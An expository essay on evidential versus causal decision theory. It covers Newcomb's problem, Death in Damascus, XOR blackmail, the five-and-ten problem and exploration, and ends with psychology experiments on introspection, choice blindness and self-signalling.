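Skyrms tested Eells's argument by modelling deliberation as a continuous process in which the player becomes more confident that she will perform whichever act currently has the higher expected utility. Which act that is depends on how much more likely the million is if she takes one box than if she takes both. Each percentage point of that difference is worth £10,000, and the second box contains only £1,000, so EDT favours taking one box whenever the difference exceeds a tenth of a percentage point.

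If deliberation leaves the gap unchanged, the player almost always ends up taking one box. To represent Eells's idea, Skyrms assumed that the gap shrinks smoothly to zero as she becomes certain of either act. Suppose the gap is 80 points when she is evenly divided and is proportional to the product of the two acts' probabilities. Starting from an even division, she leans towards one box until she is about 99.97 per cent sure of taking it. There the gap is 0.1 points and the acts look equally good. If she became any surer, taking both boxes would look better and she would drift back, so she stays there, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", as Skyrms put it. She settles on both boxes only if she starts out more than about 99.97 per cent sure of taking both.

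Eells (1984), in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, answered Skyrms with a different model, in which a player who feels some urgency to act avoids remaining undecided. Huttegger objects that a player's urgency is not part of her preferences about the outcomes, so Eells had in effect proposed a new decision theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone would push a player towards taking two boxes rather than one.

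In Huttegger's own model, the gap between the chance of the million given one box and given both closes as the player learns about her inclinations, whether or not she is becoming certain of an act. Suppose the two chances start at 90 and 10 per cent and move towards each other at the same speed. She leans towards one box until they reach 50.05 and 49.95 per cent, when each act is worth £500,500. Skyrms's player would stop at such a point, but this one is still learning about herself, so the gap keeps narrowing. She then turns towards both boxes and ends up certain to take them.

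At the end she gives the million an even chance, which is strange for someone who thinks that players who take both boxes usually find the blue one empty. Huttegger attributes this to making the two figures move symmetrically. If they can move separately, she may end up certain that she will take both boxes and that the blue one is empty.

The model provides an answer to Skyrms, since the player takes both boxes wherever she begins. But it assumes that the gap closes, and the objection about the final act is that it does not. Huttegger accepts that the gap may not close if the player believes that the demon knows more than she does about how she decides. Such a player thinks that something besides her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses is influencing her choice, which in Huttegger's terms means that she does not expect to act with integrity.

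Huttegger regards this as a special case, in which an agent expects not to be fully effective, but it may not be rare. With the usual payoffs, the player takes one box if her self-examination leaves a gap of more than a tenth of a percentage point, and few people could claim to know themselves well enough to avoid a gap that size.

### Death in Damascus

Khan applied Huttegger's model to a problem in which no act is better in every state. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, who says he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written down the city where he will look for her, and he predicts people's movements reliably. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 to her, and the journey is worth −1.

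| | Death looks in Damascus | Death looks in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Tereza stays | 0 | 10 |
| Tereza flees | 9 | −1 |

An agent following ordinary EDT stays, because Death will probably find her anyway and staying avoids the journey. CDT gives no stable advice, because whether she expects to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, the other city then looks better. In versions of CDT that model deliberation, her probability of fleeing settles slightly below one half.

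Suppose Tereza first thinks that Death has a 1 per cent chance of looking in Aleppo if she stays and a 99 per cent chance if she flees. Khan suggests that the two figures would most plausibly converge by both moving towards their average, here 50 per cent. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so she stays. But suppose she thinks Death is worse at foreseeing journeys, so that the second figure starts at 79 per cent. The average is then 40 per cent, staying is worth 4 and fleeing 5, and she flees.

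In both examples, the winning act stays ahead by exactly 1 from before deliberation begins until it ends, because the difference between the acts depends only on the *sum* of the two chances, which deliberation doesn't change. Khan shows that Tereza flees if the sum is below 0.9 and stays if it is above. In Newcomb's problem, the comparison depends on the *difference* between the two chances, so closing that difference always leads to taking both boxes.

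Tereza could reach the causal deliberator's mixture another way, but only if she learned about herself and leaned towards an act at exactly the right relative speeds. Khan concludes that the metatickle approach has so far failed to reconcile EDT and CDT. The disagreement is about beliefs, since the theories would give the same advice once Tereza's act was no evidence about Death and they used the same probabilities. The causal deliberator's estimate of where Death will look keeps following her expectations about herself, while the estimate in Huttegger's model eventually stops. It is also hard to blame EDT alone when CDT has such trouble with the case.

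Sobel's popcorn case had already shown a similar weakness. *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) grants that ideal agents who attend to their metatickles would plausibly never face a Newcomb problem in which the theories disagree, but argues that the theories would still disagree in some problems where no act is best in every state.

### How much more the predictor must know

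Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, calculated how much more the predictor must know for EDT to recommend one box. Hoang divides the player into two systems, one that estimates probabilities and one that decides, much like the two modules of the smoke-loving robots. The first system cannot be certain what the second will do. It can only forecast the decision, as the predictor does, and EDT's recommendation depends on whether the first system or the predictor has better information.

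The predictor in Hoang's version uses its data to work out a probability ω that the player will take one box. It then puts the large prize, R, in the closed box with probability ω. Let r be the sure sum in the other box, p the player's own probability that she will take one box, and σ² the variance of ω as she sees it, i.e., how widely she thinks the predictor's forecast might differ from her own.

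The theorem has three main assumptions. The player gives each act a probability strictly between 0 and 1. She believes that the predictor reasons by Bayes' rule from the same starting probabilities as she does. And she believes that it has all her data and possibly more. Comparing expected rewards conditional on each act, as EDT does, she then prefers one box if and only if

r / R ≤ σ² / (p(1 − p)).

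The proof rests on her trust in the predictor. If she learned that its forecast was ω, she would adopt ω as her own probability of taking one box, since it knows everything she knows. Her present probability p must therefore be the average of the forecasts she thinks it might have made. Given ω, the coin toss is independent of her choice, and Bayes' rule gives

P(full | one box) = p + σ² / p,

P(full | both) = p − σ² / (1 − p).

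Subtracting the second line from the first gives σ² / (p(1 − p)), the gap from Skyrms's and Huttegger's models. It must again be at least r / R, which is a tenth of a percentage point with the usual prizes. Suppose the player thinks that she is equally likely to take one box or both, and that the predictor's forecast is equally likely to be either of two figures.

| Possible forecasts of one box | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
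|---|---|---|
| 50% only | £500,000 | £501,000 |
| 49% or 51% | £500,200 | £500,800 |
| 48% or 52% | £500,800 | £500,200 |
| 10% or 90% | £820,000 | £181,000 |

The player takes both boxes in the first row, where the predictor knows nothing that she does not. In the third row she takes only one, although what the predictor knows is only enough to shift a 50% forecast by two percentage points. Hoang mentions that a philosopher who has put the problem to generations of students might become good at predicting the next student's answer. On these figures, the philosopher would only have to predict slightly better than a coin toss for the player to take one box.

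Hoang proves that σ² cannot fall as the predictor gains data, so a better-informed predictor makes taking one box look better. If the player thinks the predictor is almost certain of her choice while she is not, she prefers to take one box for any r smaller than R. The theorem does not cover cases where the player and the predictor each have data the other lacks, or where they start from different probabilities. Hoang expects the same tendency in those cases but does not prove it.

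So whether self-knowledge makes an evidentialist take both boxes depends on how it compares with the predictor's knowledge of her. She may know her beliefs and desires very well and still take one box, because the predictor knows a little more. She may also take both boxes despite knowing herself badly, because she thinks the predictor knows no more than she does.

Equal knowledge does not guarantee that the player will choose well, though. Hoang describes a predictor that has exactly the same data as the player and puts a prize in one of n closed boxes. It picks the first box that she thinks she has at most a 1 in n chance of choosing. She can work out which box that is. But with ten boxes, she must still give herself at least a 90 per cent chance of choosing wrongly, because if she had given herself more than a 10 per cent chance of choosing that box, the prize would be in another one.

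### The deterministic twin

An agent with a copy can face a problem like Newcomb's without a predictor. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who decide in separate rooms without communicating. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
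|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs match those in Newcomb's problem, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. An agent following CDT defects, since that gains her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. If the twins always make the same choice, CDT twins each receive $1,000, while EDT twins cooperate and each receive $1,000,000.

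This does not depend on the agent being ignorant of her desires. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives a version in which the agent can see that her opponent has identical source code. She knows that the code will produce the same policy for both of them, but she can only find out what that policy does by deciding.

The general formula from the screening proof still applies, with everything the agent knows about her code, inputs and desires in place of the sensor reading. Suppose that before deciding, she thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of cooperating, or 99 per cent if her twin cooperates. Cooperating then multiplies her probability that her twin cooperates by 99/50, raising it from 50 to 99 per cent. She can still learn this from her action because, although she already knows her inputs and desires, she has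 not yet worked out what follows from them.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Someone who sees one display 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048 can be fairly sure what the other will display for the same sum, although neither affects the other. They use this to distinguish a competent predictor, which also works out what the agent's decision procedure will produce, from a lesion, which does not.

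They support the distinction with an example about binding promises. Before the demon predicts, an agent following CDT would bind herself to take one box, because that would cause the demon to fill it. But she would not bind herself to give up smoking, even before any cancer had spread, because that would not lower her risk. Under their own proposal, functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of her decision procedure that would have the best results if it were produced wherever that procedure, or an accurate model of it, is used. She therefore takes one box, cooperates with her twin and smokes.

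MacDermott and colleagues point out that the causal graph of the twin case depends on what counts as changing the agent's policy. Altering the compiled program on her machine leaves her twin unaffected, but altering what the shared code compiles into everywhere changes her twin too. EDT recommends cooperation on either graph because it only conditions on the act, while a causal decision theorist who uses the first graph defects.

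An ideal agent would know everything that follows from her code, including her decision, so she would learn nothing by cooperating. But she would then give the other act a probability of zero, and EDT could not compare the two acts. Knowing her desires was meant to save her from bad advice while both acts were still open.

### XOR blackmail

In the twin case, acting on the correlation makes both agents richer. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case, from earlier work by Soares and Fallenstein, in which doing so costs the agent money. She has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a letter. It sends the letter if and only if either there are termites or she will pay, but not both (an "exclusive or", or XOR). She receives the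 letter, which explains all this.

If the predictor never errs and she pays, there are no termites and she loses only the $1,000. If she refuses, there must be termites, and she loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays under EDT. She refuses under CDT, because the termites are either there already or not, and paying will not remove them. Under EDT she still pays if the predictor errs occasionally. For example, if 1 house in 100 has termites and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about payers and refusers alike, the chance of termites is about 0.01 per cent for a recipient who pays and 50 per cent for one who refuses.

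Suppose 1,000 homeowners would always pay, 1,000 would always refuse, and 1 per cent of each group have termites. With an infallible predictor, the results are as follows.

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 10 | 10 |
| Letters received | 990 | 10 |
| Recipients with termites | 0 | 10 |
| Paid to the predictor | $990,000 | $0 |
| Total loss, including damage | $10,990,000 | $10,000,000 |

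EDT compares only people who have received a letter. Among them, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each, but refusing did not cause the termites. When people who got no letter are included, payers and refusers have the same number of infested houses, and the payers also hand over nearly a million dollars in total. Defenders of taking one box in Newcomb's problem can say that people who choose as they recommend end up richer, but a defender of paying can say so only by leaving out everyone who did not get a letter.

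Yudkowsky and Soares write that the tickle defence does not help here at all, because an agent following EDT pays even with perfect self-knowledge. Whether they are right depends on what the predictor used. Suppose it predicted from a leaning that the agent can notice, and that its predictions are correct 99 per cent of the time. If she has received the letter and notices that she leans towards refusing, the chance of termites is 50 per cent whether she pays or not. Under EDT she then refuses, as Eells would expect.

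Their claim does hold if the predictor foresees the act itself, as their infallible one does. Termites do not affect what she wants, so she cannot infer their presence from her desires, and knowing all those desires leaves the correlation in place. They say that the only way to stop an agent following EDT from paying is to set her probability of paying to zero, so that she cannot consider it. They see Eells's and Jeffrey's defences as similar ways of giving the player in Newcomb's problem a zero probability of taking one box. They object that a theory that gives good advice only to an agent already convinced that she will do the right thing can hardly be the correct account of rational choice.

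### The missing reading

In the fire case, the sensor reading is on the only path between the fire and the robot's act, so conditioning on it blocks that path. In MacDermott and colleagues' graph of Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an open path runs from the act back to the player's decision rule, and from there to the prediction and the money. The player's inputs are not on this path, so she can remember all of them without blocking it. Seeing the prediction would block it, but the demon hides the prediction from her.

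In the termite case, the agent does get a reading, but it makes matters worse. Her willingness to pay is no evidence about termites until the letter comes. The letter depends on both the termites and the prediction, so it is a collider, like Muggsy's height. It reaches her through her senses, as a sensor reading would, but it does not lie between the termites and her act. An inspector's report on the house would serve the same purpose as the heat sensor, provided that the predictor can err.

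A fire-alarm robot with a copy in another building could avoid the twins' difficulty if its rule were simple enough. If both robots sound their alarms whenever their sensors read hot, each can work out before acting what the other will do on a hot reading, so its own alarm gives it no further evidence about its copy. A robot that has to run its whole decision procedure to find out what it will do cannot know this in advance, even with a perfect record of its sensor readings and source code.

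## Knowing one's decision before making it

A robot can work out what it will do before doing it if its rule is simple enough. Suppose an engineer removes all the noise from the fire-alarm robot, so that it sounds the alarm if and only if its heat sensor reads hot, and the robot knows this. As soon as the sensor reads hot, the robot can infer that it will sound the alarm, so doing so gives it no further evidence about the fire or anything else. But EDT also needs a value for staying silent, which the robot can no longer calculate.

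### An act with probability zero

On the earlier figures, there is a fire on 32.4 per cent of days with a hot reading, and the robot expects to lose about 7.5 if it sounds the alarm. To value silence, it needs

P(fire | silent, hot) = P(fire and silent | hot) / P(silent | hot) = 0 / 0,

which is undefined. The screening proof can't supply the missing figure, because it covers only acts with a probability above zero. As Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the same thing happens to any deterministic agent in a deterministic world if its description of that world is accurate enough.

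Under CDT, the chance of fire stays at 32.4 per cent for both acts. The robot must still predict the damage that would follow if it stayed silent, which it never does, but it can use a causal model to work out how much damage a fire does without an alarm, regardless of its own habits. Building that model is difficult because, as Soares and Fallenstein note, the graph needs a single node for the act, while an accurate description of a robot contains only things like transistors.

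A defender of EDT could treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, allows for agents that have probabilities conditional on something to which they give probability zero. The robot could then use 32.4 per cent for silence too, and EDT would agree with CDT. But the probability calculus would equally allow 1 per cent or 99 per cent. Since the robot never stays silent after a hot reading, it would never get evidence that could correct the figure.

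### The five-and-ten problem

A program that reasons about its own code can assign a senseless value to an action it doesn't take. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates this with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent cares only about money and knows both its own source code and the code of its "universe", a program that pays out whichever amount the agent takes.

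The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, it can find such a proof for the statement P, "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The agent can reason as follows.

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
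2. Then my search will find it, and I will take the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The universe will pay me $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. I will not take the $10, so the second half is true as well. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false first part is true whatever the second part says.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true.

By Löb's theorem, published in 1955, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P. The agent can therefore prove P, and if it searches long enough, it finds a proof and takes the $5.

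Each step is valid, but the agent mistakenly uses the second half of P to predict what would happen if it took the $10. That half is true only because the agent won't take the $10, so more thought doesn't help. A fire-alarm robot built this way could stay silent after a hot reading because it had proved that sounding the alarm would be worse.

A contributor to the discussion *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument confuses what is provable with what the agent's search finds. The difference matters for any particular program, and it is why Demski and Garrabrant stipulate a long search. They also admit that they biased the example by making the $10 a default. An agent that looks for any proof about the payoffs, shortest first, takes the $10 in this simple universe. But if the universe's code is harder to analyse, the genuine proof lengthens much more than the spurious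 one, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5. This forecast is absurd but harmless, because she is taking the better bill, whereas the agent makes an equally absurd forecast about the better bill.

### Uncertainty about the act

An obvious fix is to give silence a small probability, because the robot may know its code but can't be certain of its hardware. The ratio is then defined, but its value depends on what would make the robot fall silent.

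| What might silence the robot after a hot reading | Chance of fire if it sounds the alarm | Chance of fire if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.4% | undefined |
| A rare fault, ten times as likely without a fire | 32.4% | 4.6% |
| A rare fault, ten times as likely with a fire | 32.4% | 82.8% |
| A rare fault unconnected with fires | 32.4% | 32.4% |

These figures depend only on the ratio between the fault's two rates, not on how rare the fault is. In the second row, EDT recommends silence, as it did for the leaky robot. Uncertainty about the act thus makes the comparison possible again, but it can also fully restore the evidential link.

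Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain it will take the worse of two acts, and that it will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Given that it takes the better act, it has probably been damaged and should pay a large sum to be reset, so EDT may rank that act below the worse one. The agent then keeps choosing the worse act and never gets ordinary evidence about the better one.

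Faulty proofs can also arise under uncertainty. According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can often repeat the whole faulty argument on the assumption that it does.

### Deviating at random

A stronger repair is to make the agent occasionally take each act, which researchers call epsilon-exploration. If a random number generator sometimes makes the robot stay silent, the last row of the table applies, and EDT and CDT agree. Over many hot readings, the robot can also learn what it loses by staying silent. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its normal choices.

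Exploring means that the robot sometimes does the wrong thing. If it stays silent after 1 hot reading in 100, its expected loss rises by only about 0.25 per reading, but it ignores 1 in 100 of the fires that its sensor detects. In the comments under *Decision Theory*, a 2018 post by abramdemski and Garrabrant, Garrabrant adds that an exploring agent will sometimes do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. An agent that could simulate what would have happened under other random draws might avoid most of this risk, but what it learned would be reliable only if nothing around it reacted to what it did in the simulations.

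Random deviation also removes links that some defenders of EDT want to keep. Suppose the demon in Newcomb's problem predicts a player's usual choice but not her random deviations, which make up 1 in 100 of her choices.

| Player's usual choice | Result when she takes one box | Result when she takes both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | £1,000,000 | £1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | £0 | £1,000 |

A player who usually takes one box notices that she gets £1,000 more when she happens to take both. If she therefore switches to taking both, the demon starts leaving the blue box empty. In her records, taking both boxes still earns more, so she doesn't switch back. Garrabrant remarks that an agent given private randomness that changes nothing else in the world effectively has a causal counterfactual, which lets it implement causal decision theory (CDT).

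Demski and Garrabrant give a more everyday example. Someone applying to be a security guard is interviewed by a very good judge of character. If the applicant steals only at random and very rarely, the interviewer may not foresee it, so the applicant learns that stealing is profitable. But an applicant who stole habitually would not get the job. By exploring, an agent learns the results of doing something unpredictably, which may differ from the results of being the kind of agent that does it.

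### Keeping the output unknown

The remaining repairs prevent the agent from knowing its output until it has computed it. A contributor to *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* describes a version in which the agent's source code is not among the axioms of its proof search. The search can't prove that finding P would lead the agent to take the $5, so the argument stops at step 2. The contributor notes a drawback, which is that this restores a barrier between the decision process and everything else. Embedded agency was supposed to do without such a barrier.

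Under the "chicken rule", the agent can examine its code, but if it ever proves that it will take one bill, it takes the other. If its proofs are sound, it can therefore never prove in advance what it will do. Garrabrant says that such an agent will prove the correct payoffs for both bills, given enough time. The rule was designed for a system that also proves everything that follows from what it has proved. A haphazard prover might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take the $5", so the rule would never apply and the faulty argument could go through. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a similar claim about free agents in general, that one can't always predict what they will do, even with full information about them and no randomness in how they decide.

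The fire-alarm robot can be uncertain of its output without harm, as long as its sensor reading screens off its act from the fire, so that the act adds no evidence about the fire once the reading is known. An act does provide evidence again when something else in the world depends on the same computation, as the deterministic twin does.

The faulty proof can return when an agent has a twin. In another of Garrabrant's comments, two copies of an agent each choose between $5 and $10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Each copy ignores any proof about its own action, but it can prove that the two will match, and Löb's theorem lets it prove that its twin will take the $5, so taking the $10 seems to pay nothing. Each copy can also prove that taking the $10 pays $10. If the programmer has told the copies to take the $5 when proofs conflict, both will take it.

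### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

Some philosophers think an agent shouldn't predict its choice while still making it. Isaac Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that a choosing agent gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all. On the weak thesis, the noiseless robot has no choice to make after a hot reading, so there are no options for EDT to compare. On the strong thesis, the ratio in EDT's formula is undefined even when the agent is unsure what it will do, though EDT could still use conditional probabilities taken as basic.

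Wolfgang Spohn supported the strong thesis in 1977 with an argument about bets. Suppose a woman prefers staying in to going out by a margin worth 4, and you offer her a bet that she will go out. If the bet costs 10 and pays 15, she can gain 5, so she should take it and go out. If it costs 4 and pays 6, she can gain only 2, so she should refuse it and stay in. The price is two thirds of the payout in both bets, so her response depends on the size of the gain and doesn't reveal how likely she thinks she is to go out.

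Levi further argues that an agent that prefers act *a* to act *b* should be willing to pay almost any price up to the full payout for a bet on *a*, because it can take the bet and then do *a*. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent is certain that it will do *a*, so by the weak thesis *b* is not an available option. The only available options would then be the rational ones, and rules of rational choice would never exclude any available option. To avoid this, Levi denies that deliberating agents should have probabilities for the acts they are choosing between.

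Rabinowicz replies that betting on an act is different from deciding to do it. Someone unsure whether they will do *a* may be willing to both bet on *a* and do it, but unwilling to take the bet on its own, just as a driver may be willing to swerve and accelerate but not simply to accelerate. Levi (2007) answers in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that an agent considering the bet on its own is no longer deliberating about *a*. Rabinowicz concludes instead that bets measure probability poorly when offering one changes what the agent will do. This seems right for robots at least, since an engineer could read a forecast from a robot's memory without offering it a bet.

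Spohn also argued that such a forecast would be useless, because an agent chooses the act it likes best however probable that act is. Rabinowicz answers that agents can use forecasts to avoid wasting thought on options they will almost certainly reject. Forecasts also explain why somebody facing Death in Damascus keeps changing her mind. An agent that had good evidence yesterday about what it would choose doesn't lose that evidence when it starts to deliberate.

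Levi thinks the dispute affects Newcomb's problem. Suppose the player knows that 95 per cent of the people whom the demon expects to take one box do so, and that 5 per cent of those it expects to take both take only one. To find her chance of getting the million if she takes one box, she must also know how often the demon predicts one box. If it does so half the time, the chance is 95 per cent, and if it does so 1 time in 100, the chance is 16 per cent. But these figures also fix the probability that she takes one box, at 50 per cent in the first case and 5.9 per cent in the second. Levi concludes that this isn't a proper decision problem, so it can't be a case in which EDT and CDT conflict. The difficulty doesn't arise if the player knows instead how often the demon is right about people who make each choice.

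### Forecasts that make themselves true

Jim Joyce, a causal decision theorist, holds that agents can have beliefs about their coming decisions and need them to understand their own agency. He defends this view against Levi in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), and Liu and Price (2019) set out his model in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. As an act comes to look better, the agent grows more confident that it will choose that act, and it has decided once it is certain. Such beliefs are self-fulfilling, so the agent may hold them whatever its past behaviour suggests, but it may not use them as reasons for the act. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* objects that this relies on an unexplained ability to believe at will, and describes an alternative on which agents seem free because they don't know what they will decide.

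On Joyce's account, a robot could learn its decision only by making it. This knowledge would come too late to serve as a sensor reading, which must be available while the robot is still comparing its options.

Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) rejects even the strong thesis's ban on ordinary forecasts. He argues that agents usually have better evidence about their own choices than onlookers do. He also argues that if you estimated what some unidentified person would choose and then discovered that the person was you, it would be odd if you had to give up your estimate. If Hájek is right, a robot may well be able to predict its own act, but the better its predictions are, the closer it comes to the case in which EDT must divide by zero.

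Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps of this kind are normal while an agent updates its beliefs. A detective who was 75 per cent sure that the butler did it, and is now considering new evidence, has no settled estimate until she finishes thinking. They add that a deliberating agent answers "what will I do?" by answering "what should I do?". If a host asks a guest whether he will have toast and then whether he expects to order it, the host has asked the same question twice. Liu and Price accept that a phone in the guest's pocket could predict his order, but they don't count the phone as part of the choosing agent.

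Whether a robot can predict its own choice may therefore depend on how its builder divides the robot into parts. Liu and Price imagine two machines that move left or right at random. One tosses an internal coin and can estimate the result during the toss. The other unplugs its whole processor and tosses that, so it can't estimate anything until the processor is back in place. A robot with a separate forecasting module resembles the first machine, and EDT could use the module's forecasts as long as they were less than certain. Either machine could still record a command after issuing it, and a robot needs only that record to tell later that it set off the alarm itself.

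## Experiments on people

A robot with a log of its commands can check afterwards whether it pressed the button. People rely on memory and introspection, and the defender in the fire-alarm thread thought humans were bad at this. If that weakness explains why EDT goes wrong for people, they must both misjudge why they act and treat their acts as evidence about facts that those acts do not cause. Psychologists have mostly tested these two tendencies separately.

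### The reasons people give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed earlier research on how well people explain their own behaviour and added some small experiments. In one, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

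These people could see all four pairs and where each one lay, so they knew their inputs. But they did not know which input had influenced their choice, and this kind of ignorance can make an act look like evidence when it isn't. A shopper who thinks she responded to the knit will take her choice as a sign that the right-hand pair is better made. In the terms of the screening proof, she underestimates how likely she was to choose that pair if it was no better than the others.

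In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first example that came to mind of various kinds of things. Learning the pairs raised the frequency of related answers from 10 to 20 per cent. For instance, students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

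People also credit causes that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55 per cent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched in quiet.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it, as an onlooker would. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by giving women a job applicant's file and varying five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the file guessed what the effects would be. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

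| Quality rated | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, where most people know what ought to count, but the observers were just as accurate. On the other three qualities, the readers' reports had little to do with what had influenced them, yet still resembled the observers' guesses.

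Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their experiments. Some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Others may have been right that something else mattered more to them. Nisbett and Wilson had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They asked their questions seconds or minutes after the event, so the results do not rule out that people could report influences more accurately with training or if someone interrupted them while they were deciding.

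A proponent of the tickle defence can accept most of this. Nisbett and Wilson think that people may have no access to the processes behind a choice, but that they know private facts such as their sensations, emotions and plans better than observers do. The defence only requires the smoker in the lesion case to know that she has a craving, not how the craving led her to light the cigarette.

Some of the earlier research in the review is a greater problem for the defence, because it concerns feelings themselves. In an experiment by Valins and Ray, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides of them while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed calm. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but thought they were noise. But the two groups did not differ in how frightened of snakes they said they were. In most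 of the comparable studies in the review, behaviour also changed while reported feelings did not. A questionnaire may simply be a less sensitive measure of fear than how close someone will go to a snake, but these results suggest that many ordinary people are among Lewis's agents who do not know their own minds.

### Choice blindness

Most of this evidence comes from comparing groups, so it cannot show which individuals were wrong about themselves. Any one shopper who picked the right-hand stockings might have picked the same pair in any position. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment that could identify individuals who were wrong. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter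 used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

After the researchers excluded two people who saw through a badly performed trick, there were 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of them, or 13 per cent, at the time. Adding every swap they identified in later interviews raised this to at most 26 per cent, even counting those named by people who also picked out untouched pictures. Swaps between faces that looked less alike were no easier to notice. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted such a swap.

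Participants were as confident, detailed and emotional when explaining choices they had not made as when explaining their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for instance by praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

This experiment comes closest to the defender's first claim, that a robot could always tell whether it had triggered the alarm. The participants could not reliably tell whether the outcome they saw was the one they had produced. A robot that logged its choice and compared the log with the picture would have caught every swap.

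The experiment is weaker evidence about what caused the original choices. A reason that fits only the swapped face cannot have produced the choice, but the participant may have had a real reason and forgotten it a few seconds later. The stakes were also low, and participants had no reason to suspect a swap. Johansson and colleagues are certain that most people would have spotted the swaps if asked to look for them. Some participants may have noticed and been too polite to say so, though Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that the interviews afterwards had ruled this out.

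The method also lets researchers continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, wrote that the 1977 paper was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, yet no experimental programme was following it up. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, has since used choice blindness to study how introspection fails without people realising it.

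### Cold water and healthy hearts

People can misjudge their motives without treating their actions as evidence. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested whether people treat their actions as evidence, with an experiment structured like the smoking lesion problem. Thirty-eight undergraduates each held a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear. The experimenters then told them that people have one of two types of heart, that one type goes with a longer life, and that exercise affects cold tolerance differently in each type. Some students learned that tolerance rises after exercise in people with the healthy type, and others that it falls. Everyone then pedalled an exercise bike for a minute and put their arm back in the water.

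Most of the students changed their tolerance in the direction that meant good news. Exercise alone cannot explain this, because it would have changed both groups' tolerance in the same direction. Keeping an arm in cold water does not improve the heart, so someone who cares only about comfort and health has no reason under CDT to keep it there longer. Under EDT they may have a reason, if they believe their tolerance is still a sign of their heart type.

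Most of the students denied having tried to change their tolerance. A "significant minority" admitted trying, and they were pessimistic about their hearts, as Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010) point out in *Self-deception as self-signalling*. Their pessimism makes sense, because a result you have forced is poor evidence. Suppose half of people have a healthy heart, and that without any special effort, tolerance rises in 80 per cent of them and in 20 per cent of everyone else. Someone whose tolerance rises then has an 80 per cent chance of having a healthy heart. But if everyone holds on longer regardless of their heart, a rise leaves the chance at 50 per cent.

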